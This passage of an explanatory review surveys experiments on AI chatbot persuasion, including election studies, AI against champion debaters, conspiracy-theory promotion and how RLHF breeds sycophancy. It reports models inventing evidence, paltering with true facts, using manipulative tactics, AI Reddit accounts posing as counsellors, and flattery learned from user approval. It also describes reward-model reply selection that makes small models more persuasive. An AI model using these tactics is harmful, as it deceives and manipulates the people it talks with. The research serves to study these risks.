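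The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with more than 1,500 and 2,100 people, and got effects about three times as large. Supporters of the other candidate moved by up to 10 points. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that roughly one in ten respondents there switched their vote when asked how they would vote that day. An experiment in Massachusetts on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, while many had probably never thought much about psychedelics. The pattern roughly fits the idea that a chatbot's arguments work best on people who haven't heard them before.

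There is more direct evidence that information mattered. When the researchers prevented the chatbot from citing facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. The claims it presented as facts weren't always true.

In all three countries, the chatbots moved opponents more than they encouraged existing supporters. We'd expect the reverse if people mainly took from a conversation whatever confirmed their view. The comparison is slightly biased against the confirmation explanation, because a voter who starts at 95 out of 100 has little room to become more enthusiastic. But regardless of how supporters responded, opponents moved toward a view they didn't want to hear.

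These experiments had no human persuaders, and advertising is a weak substitute because an advert can't answer objections. A volunteer who spent the same few minutes with each voter might have done as well as the chatbot.

### AI against champions and professionals

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were good at persuading and had reason to try. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They registered their plans for all four in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

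The first three experiments were about politics. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were instructed to rely on information, the most effective strategy in earlier studies.

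The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a random sample of people from an online research platform. The second was the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The fourth was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

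| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation in bonuses; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation in bonuses; same prizes; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
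| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes; issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI outperformed the debaters, even though the debaters had voted on which proposals everyone would argue for. Despite years of competitive debating, eight hours of research and a chance to win £1,000, the debaters outperformed random members of the public by only 3.6 points, a smaller gap than AI's lead over the debaters.

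Averages might hide a few gifted individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. In the first two experiments, the best human's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, because anyone can get lucky in 20 conversations. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. So it seems that nobody they tested was better than the AI at this task.

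AI also persuaded more people to switch sides. Among people who began opposed to a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with human persuaders. These figures count anyone who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so people who began just short of it needed to move only slightly, but that was equally true in the conversations with humans.

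AI's lead was largest among the people who had agreed least at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for someone at the 75th. Part of this difference must arise because people who already agreed strongly had little room to move up the scale, which limits how far one persuader can outperform another. The lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

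These results bear on whether AI persuasion depends on the system's superiority or on people's search for confirmation, because the participants had not chosen the subject or the persuader and were not being given an answer they had asked for. AI still changed their views, and by more than skilled people did. The experiments don't show how much confirmation matters when people do choose, because participants had no such choice.

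### The test at human speed

The AI could have won by reasoning better, understanding people better, or just writing more. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. Over six exchanges, the AI wrote about 1,800 words and a world-class debater wrote about 320.

The second experiment tested ways to close this gap from both sides. On the human side, 43 debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more checkable claims. Their effect on people's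 views rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points in the first experiment alone and 4.1 after the coaching.

For the other end, the researchers slowed the AI down. They held back each reply for a random time averaging 92 seconds, and instructed the models to write about 51 words. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the team reset it every day to steer the overall average towards that of the debaters:

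next target = (51 − share of sample collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

If a model had averaged 60 words after 40 per cent of the conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

Participants then met the ordinary AI, the slowed AI or a coached debater. The ordinary AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The slowed AI did 4.2 points worse than the ordinary version and tied with the debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 and a margin of error of less than two points either way. Because assignment was random, the restrictions on speed and length must have caused that drop, which removed AI's whole lead over the best human group.

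People get less information from a shorter conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. People who talked with the slowed version rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less; both ratings fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by half as much. They also found the slowed version more human.

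Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of human persuader or a different version of AI. The average number of claims in a group accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). The relationship also held among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. When a statistical model included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team could no longer detect a reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

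So this is evidence for the crudest kind of superiority, speed and volume. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers randomly assigned the speed and length limits but only observed the number of claims, and 13 group averages can correlate for other reasons. They also changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more, or whether a fast AI limited to short messages would have kept some of its lead.

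The claim counts don't fit perfectly either. The paper gives the coached debaters' 54 per cent increase as about 1.6 extra claims, so they made between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 in messages of similar length and was no more persuasive. If the two counts are comparable, the debaters may have chosen better claims or had some other skill that the count doesn't measure.

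Volume explains AI's lead over the experts, but not how a model restricted to 55 words at a time could match champion debaters who had trained for the task. It doesn't explain the result of the earlier GPT-4 experiment either. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and it still did at least as well as the human participants, who wrote more.

It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a given person cares about, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total did (R² = 0.75), so the benefit doesn't seem to come from accuracy alone. People may instead have less time to think of objections when a 300-word reply arrives one second after they send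 their message.

Liu and colleagues proposed another explanation, the confident tone of language models. In their quiz, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than humans did, and this statistically accounted for part of its lead, while its much longer messages did not clearly do so. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, however, AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them left its lead intact. Confidence may still have helped in the quiz, which used different models and a different task, but it can't be the general reason AI persuades better than humans.

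The chat platform's rules also slowed the human persuaders, which affects how the result should be read. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send information much faster.

### Getting people to give money

Moving a slider on a survey requires no sacrifice, but in the fourth experiment participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The task was familiar to them, except that they normally talk to people aloud.

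Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher after talking with the AI, but most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. Participants rated the AI as more informative, more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, though these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

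Volume may not explain this result too. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so for this experiment the researchers told the AI to focus on concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They didn't test an AI slowed to human speed, so the experiment can't show whether the AI would have kept its lead at that speed. Giving up 20 pence of an unexpected bonus is also easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own account.

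### What was left after several months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. The 2,782 people who answered the political questions had talked with a persuader five to ten months earlier, and for most of them it had been about ten months.

| Effect compared with the control group (points) | Right after the conversation | 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

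In a follow-up that the team had not registered in advance, about a seventh of AI's effect remained. The human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

An effect of 1.9 points remained most of a year after a single short conversation. That is impressive, and it suggests that people weren't merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which counts against the idea that it had only overwhelmed people. Still, six-sevenths of the change had gone, so a campaign that relied on one conversation would have to hold it shortly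 before the vote.

The decay was also much greater than in the conspiracy experiment, where the effect lasted at least two months. The follow-ups came at different times, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The difference may also arise because people who have heard specific rebuttals of a conspiracy theory don't easily go back to it, while those who changed their minds about a policy keep hearing from the other side. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain the change or add to it.

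### Outside the experiment

The participants in all these studies were paid volunteers who agreed to a conversation, and most finished it. AI kept its lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, including groups defined by age and politics, but we can't infer from this how persuasive it would be with people who would never have signed up.

The persuaders were strangers and communicated only in writing. A friend, doctor or colleague starts with trust that a debater on an anonymous platform doesn't have. Speech might also help humans, partly because people talk much faster than they type. AI's lead disappeared when both sides wrote at the same rate, so a spoken contest could turn out quite differently, although the researchers note that video has added little to the persuasiveness of political messages in other studies. Experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople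 have not been tested either.

The biggest obstacle to persuasion is getting people to talk to the chatbot. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside an experiment can ignore a persuasive chatbot and hear plenty of opposing arguments. People who disagree are the most open to being moved, but they are also the least likely to choose a chatbot that argues against them, since many people pick one that shares their politics.

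Telling people that they are talking to AI may not protect them much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, and the voters in the *Nature* experiments moved even though they knew what the chatbot was for. The number of people who take part limits the overall effect. If a campaign got one opponent in a hundred to talk with its chatbot for 15 minutes, and each of them moved by 13 points, the average opponent would move by 0.13 points, before any of the effect faded.

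## What makes one AI system more persuasive than another?

If AI persuades people because it reasons better than they do, the most capable models should be much more persuasive than the weakest. Researchers can test this by having different systems argue for the same positions and varying one thing at a time, such as a model's size, its training, its instructions or what it knows about the person.

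Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 individuals, many of whom took part more than once. People rated a political statement before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Some of the team later used the same before-and-after ratings when they set AI against champion debaters.

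A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which moved them 6.1 points.

### Bigger models

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computation its developer used to teach it to predict text. Each tenfold increase went with 1.59 more points of persuasion, with a margin of error from 1.07 to 2.13. As a formula:

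gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation ÷ old computation)

Doubling the computation would add about half a point, and multiplying it by 100 would add 3.2 points. The leading models of the time had an effect of about 10.6 points.

Commercial models differ in much besides size, so the clearest evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The team gave a set of open models identical post-training and found that each tenfold increase in computation raised persuasiveness by 1.83 points. The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, which corresponds to a difference of nearly 7 points. A competent model is therefore considerably more persuasive than a weak one.

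Among the commercial models, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, even though outside estimates suggest those two took roughly five and twelve times as much computation as GPT-4o. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was about the same size as the March one but had an effect of 8.6 points. Across all the conditions of the third experiment, the newer version led the older one by 3.5 points, slightly more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in size.

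Intelligence may still matter, because post-training can improve a model's reasoning as well as its manner. OpenAI does not disclose its methods, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive because it reasoned better, wrote more or seemed friendlier.

### Training a model to persuade

The team also trained models specifically for persuasion, and in that case we do know what changed. One method was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

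Reward modelling, which uses a second model to score the chatbot's replies, worked better. The team trained this scoring model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they had measured how far people's opinions moved. It learned to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent only the one that the scoring model rated most persuasive.

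Suppose someone opposes a higher speed limit because it would cause accidents. One candidate reply might cite crash statistics from abroad, another might appeal to personal freedom, and a third might be a question about what worries the person most. The scoring model selects one based on what persuaded earlier participants.

In the 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reward modelling added 2.32 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. It raised the effect of the smaller of the two open models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), from about 6 points to about 9. That made the Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much computation to train. This increase of about half is close to the paper's headline figure for post-training, a gain of up to 51 per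 cent.

A small model can presumably catch up in this way because it already writes some persuasive replies, and the scoring model discards the many weaker ones. Reward modelling helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

Reward modelling raised the system's persuasive effect by half without altering the Llama model, which learned no new facts and got no better at logic. This is evidence against the view that superior persuasion is a by-product of general intelligence.

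However, the full system also included a large scoring model, a version of GPT-4o, which scored every candidate reply. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. They may be right, but such people would also need tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. They would also need either access to a large scoring model or a small one that works as well, and the experiment didn't test a small one.

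Choosing replies only by their expected effect is also a clear case of what Klenk's indifference view counts as manipulative.

### Instructions and personal details

An operator, the person or company that sets up a chatbot for others to use, can change how it argues simply by instructing it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The simplest, only to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more.

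Two strategies from earlier research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing ties a policy to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views at length before offering any argument. Both start from what the listener already thinks, so we might expect them to do well if people are mainly persuaded by what fits their existing views. They may still work better for human persuaders, who can seem more sincere when asking about someone's values.

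The team tried three ways of personalising the arguments. They gave some models the person's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that included such details along with age, gender, education and politics. In the third method, the scoring model used the details to choose replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point.

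| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward modelling, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal details | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The small gain from personalisation suggests that much the same arguments work on most people. But the experiments measured only the added effect of giving the chatbot information about someone beforehand. Without that information, a chatbot still learns a lot about a person over seven turns of conversation and can answer the objections they raise.

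The most successful instruction, to use facts and evidence, also produced the most fact-checkable claims. Under it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. As in the contest with debaters, the number of claims was correlated with persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation between the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

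Claim density doesn't explain everything, though. With reward modelling, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions and may not apply exactly here, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the scoring model had also learned which claims to use, or how to present them.

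### The cost in accuracy

The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). It rated 81 per cent of all the claims as more accurate than not.

Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. The instruction to use facts and evidence cut the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Reward modelling lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9 points without making them more persuasive.

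Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what someone could achieve by using every method together. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of AI model, training, instruction and personalisation. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The AI models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions. This raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to about seven.

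The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the team told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. After the team accounted for the total number of claims in a conversation, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasion. A likelier explanation is that a model that has to produce 25 claims runs short of well-supported ones.

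### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Political opinions are seldom simply true or false, so they are a poor test of whether persuasion favours the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used conspiracy theories instead in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

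In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models from four companies. There was no control group without persuasion, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

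| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

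When the chatbots were free to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, the difference between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was small enough to be due to chance. Among the newer models, Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against the theories, while Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive when arguing for them. But the truth more often produced large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

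Claude raised belief in the theories the most, even though it made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok when arguing for them. The three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish how false claims affect persuasion, but the pattern fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found about inaccurate claims.

The experiments also give some evidence against the idea that people are persuaded mainly because they want confirmation. People had picked theories they half believed, so a chatbot that argued for the theory was backing their suspicions. In the first two experiments, people found this chatbot less adversarial than the one that argued against the theory, rated its arguments as stronger and reported learning more from it. A pooled analysis of all four experiments gives the opposite ranking, and the main text doesn't explain why. But the supportive chatbot didn't move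 people further than the opposing one. This is a weak test, because the researchers deliberately excluded committed believers, who may want confirmation more.

### Corrections, rules and refusals

Participants who had heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory all learned afterwards that it might have used false information. They also talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level, so the new beliefs could evidently be reversed. But the correction came within minutes, from a chatbot with access to the whole earlier conversation, and people misled at home would rarely get anything similar.

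Telling GPT-4o to be accurate also worked as prevention. It reduced the model's effect when arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds, but hardly changed its effect when arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory but did not really do so, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64 per cent of its earlier effect.

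This seems to conflict with the finding that false claims add nothing to persuasion. The two results are compatible if persuasion depends on how many claims the chatbot can make. Each side of a question about taxes has plenty of true claims to support it, so a persuader gains little by making things up. A false theory has fewer, so a chatbot that isn't allowed to make things up has less to say. A weakness of this comparison is that the groups were not randomly assigned. They came from separate experiments, in which the participants' average ages were 48 and 59.

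Even under the accuracy rule, the chatbot raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points while making few false claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot can dwell on a suspicious coincidence and leave out the innocent explanation. Without the rule, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points.

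In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok all got instructions to promote a conspiracy theory, with permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations, while the other three models complied in 88 to 97 per cent. GPT-5.2 refused outright in 16 per cent and argued against the theory in most of the rest. People assigned to hear it promote a theory ended up believing that theory 14 points less. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly resists this kind of misuse, although most had not.

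People were also more careful about repeating the theory than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would have publicly supported the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after any of the models argued for it.

### Do people lower their guard, or fall for tricks?

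A chatbot might also persuade people because they think it is impartial. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, cites evidence that users see chatbots as "neutral" or "objective". Costello and colleagues asked people to rate the chatbot's bias on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating was close to the midpoint, at 0.14 when the chatbot argued for the theory and 0.19 when it argued against it.

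People therefore didn't much trust the chatbot to be neutral, but they also didn't rate it lower for inventing evidence. A reputation for impartiality may help, but chatbots evidently don't need one to persuade people, since the voters in the election experiments knew the chatbot's purpose. To find out how much such a reputation adds, researchers would have to vary how impartial a chatbot seems while keeping its claims the same.

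Chatbots may also persuade people through psychological tricks. In the best-known field experiment on this, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. People use this Reddit forum to post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The system wrote sixteen replies to each post and had a language model pick the best in a tournament, much as a scoring model picks replies in reward modelling. For some replies, the system also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which it had guessed from their earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment, which ended in scandal.

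*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 93 per cent of them, the account disagreed with the other person at some point, and in 73 per cent it also conceded something or expressed agreement. Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources, and about 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. In 43 per cent, the account claimed an identity, such as that of a trauma counsellor. The comments were more adversarial than human counter-arguments on the forum and used more appeals to authority.

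Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for reasoning that can mislead. They found the availability heuristic, judging something to be common because examples come easily to mind, in 44 per cent of the comments and confirmation bias in 24 per cent. They coded a bias only when the comment itself displayed it, so the 24 per cent refers to one-sided reasoning by the chatbot, not flattery of the reader's views. The audit didn't measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind, and the released data don't identify which model wrote each comment.

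Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) examined whether manipulative tactics work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had hidden instructions to favour one option. For some participants, it was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. For others, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A control group read information cards that were also slanted, so the studies measured what the conversation added to one-sided information.

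Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to commit to a related action and whether to put money behind it. Gemini used manipulative tactics when told to, and changed both beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used the tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. The results differed between subjects and countries, so a tactic that fails in one setting might work in another.

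One reason for the weak link may be that the studies counted every change of mind as a success, including changes that came from good arguments. A model could use few tricks and still persuade many people, so a developer can't judge its influence by counting the tricks in its conversations. This explanation also fits the levers study, where plain information was more persuasive than the psychological strategies.

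### The model, the operator and the audience

A model can supply relevant claims on almost any subject, and larger models have more to draw on. A model's persuasiveness also depends partly on whether it will do what an operator asks, which developers determine through post-training. GPT-5.2's refusals, for example, reversed the direction of its effect.

The operator decides which side the chatbot takes, whether it may invent evidence and whether a second model selects its replies. These choices can affect persuasiveness more than large differences in model size. When Costello and colleagues changed GPT-4o's instructions to require accuracy, the model's effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points. That is more than twice what Hackenburg and colleagues' formula predicts from a hundredfold change in computation, although the subjects were too different for an exact comparison.

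The audience's part in persuasion depends on whether people have the time and means to check claims. In the GPT-4o conversations about conspiracy theories, the chatbot made 12 or 13 specific, checkable claims about the theory in a little over five minutes. Few people could look up more than two claims a minute, even if they wanted to. When a second chatbot checked the claims for them, participants changed their minds back, so they were probably not indifferent to the facts.

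Some people were easier to persuade than others, whichever side the chatbot argued. Those who already trusted AI more changed their views more, while people who used it often changed theirs less, perhaps because they had caught it making mistakes. Politics, age and religion made no reliable difference.

In all these experiments, someone other than the user decided what the chatbot should argue for. In everyday use there is often no such person, so what the chatbot argues for depends on the user's own words, the model's default slant, or what the model learned from training on users' approval.

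## Why do chatbots agree with their users?

Suppose someone types, "I'm fairly sure the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Is that right?" A language model that has only learned to predict text might confirm the mistake or correct it, because people have written plenty of both. Post-training changes how likely each answer is, and it can make agreement more likely even if the developers don't want that.

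### How training comes to reward agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually compare two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to score well while keeping it fairly close to its earlier version.

Raters' choices can already favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues, whose 2023 paper supplied the popular definition of sycophancy, found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities (reported in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). Raters may feel that such an answer is kinder, or they may share the user's mistake.

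A preference for agreement is different from a default slant. If raters prefer answers that back gun control when the user supports it and answers that oppose it when the user doesn't, the reward model learns to score agreement itself highly.

The usual reward model assumes that an answer's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

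Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. As an invented example, suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 62 times out of 100 when the two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model fits those choices best by giving agreement a bonus of 0.5.

The final stage of training turns scores into behaviour. In the ideal case, where training fully reaches its goal, the result is:

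trained probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. A small β lets the reward pull the model further away. (Shapira and colleagues write β the other way up, so a large value in their paper means a stronger pull.)

With β = 0.25, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the original model endorsed the user's mistake 40 per cent of the time, its odds of agreeing were 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. Training raises the odds to 4.9, so a modest preference among raters, 62 to 38, increases the model's rate of agreement from 40 to 83 per cent.

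The same bonus has much less effect on a model that was nearly certain of the facts before training. If it endorsed the mistake 1 per cent of the time before, it does so about 7 per cent of the time afterwards. We should therefore expect the most sycophancy on questions where the model was uncertain before training.

Raters can also prefer agreement most of the time without the reward model giving it a bonus. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where that answer is very bad. The bonus is the average logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, which is slightly negative here (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09). Gentle training would then make the chatbot agree less. Strong training is harder to predict, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh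 the rest.

To test how often reward models score agreement higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question they generated 128 answers, telling the model to endorse the mistake in half and correct it in the other half. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They scored the corrections higher on the rest, so the same training could make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others.

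The team tested this prediction by keeping only the highest-scoring of several answers, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did to make a small model more persuasive. Choosing from more answers increased agreement where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and reduced it where correction scored higher.

These results show that the mechanism works with public reward models, but companies don't publish the ones they use to train their commercial chatbots. Shapira and colleagues say the earlier evidence that this kind of training strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational. Some of the tendency may also come from the text the models first learn from, in which people often go along with each other.

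In principle, developers could fix this simply by subtracting 0.5 from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief, which would return the model in the example to 40 per cent. But they would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and a chatbot can endorse a belief just by choosing what to mention.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when users rate the answers to their own messages. An independent rater might notice a mistake that the user can't see. The thumbs-up button in a chat window collects ratings from the users themselves.

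### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April 2025 update, which OpenAI later withdrew, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data were.

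Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour more agreeable answers.

The model did well in automated tests before release, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

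The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether people liked the answers. A more flattering model would score higher on both.

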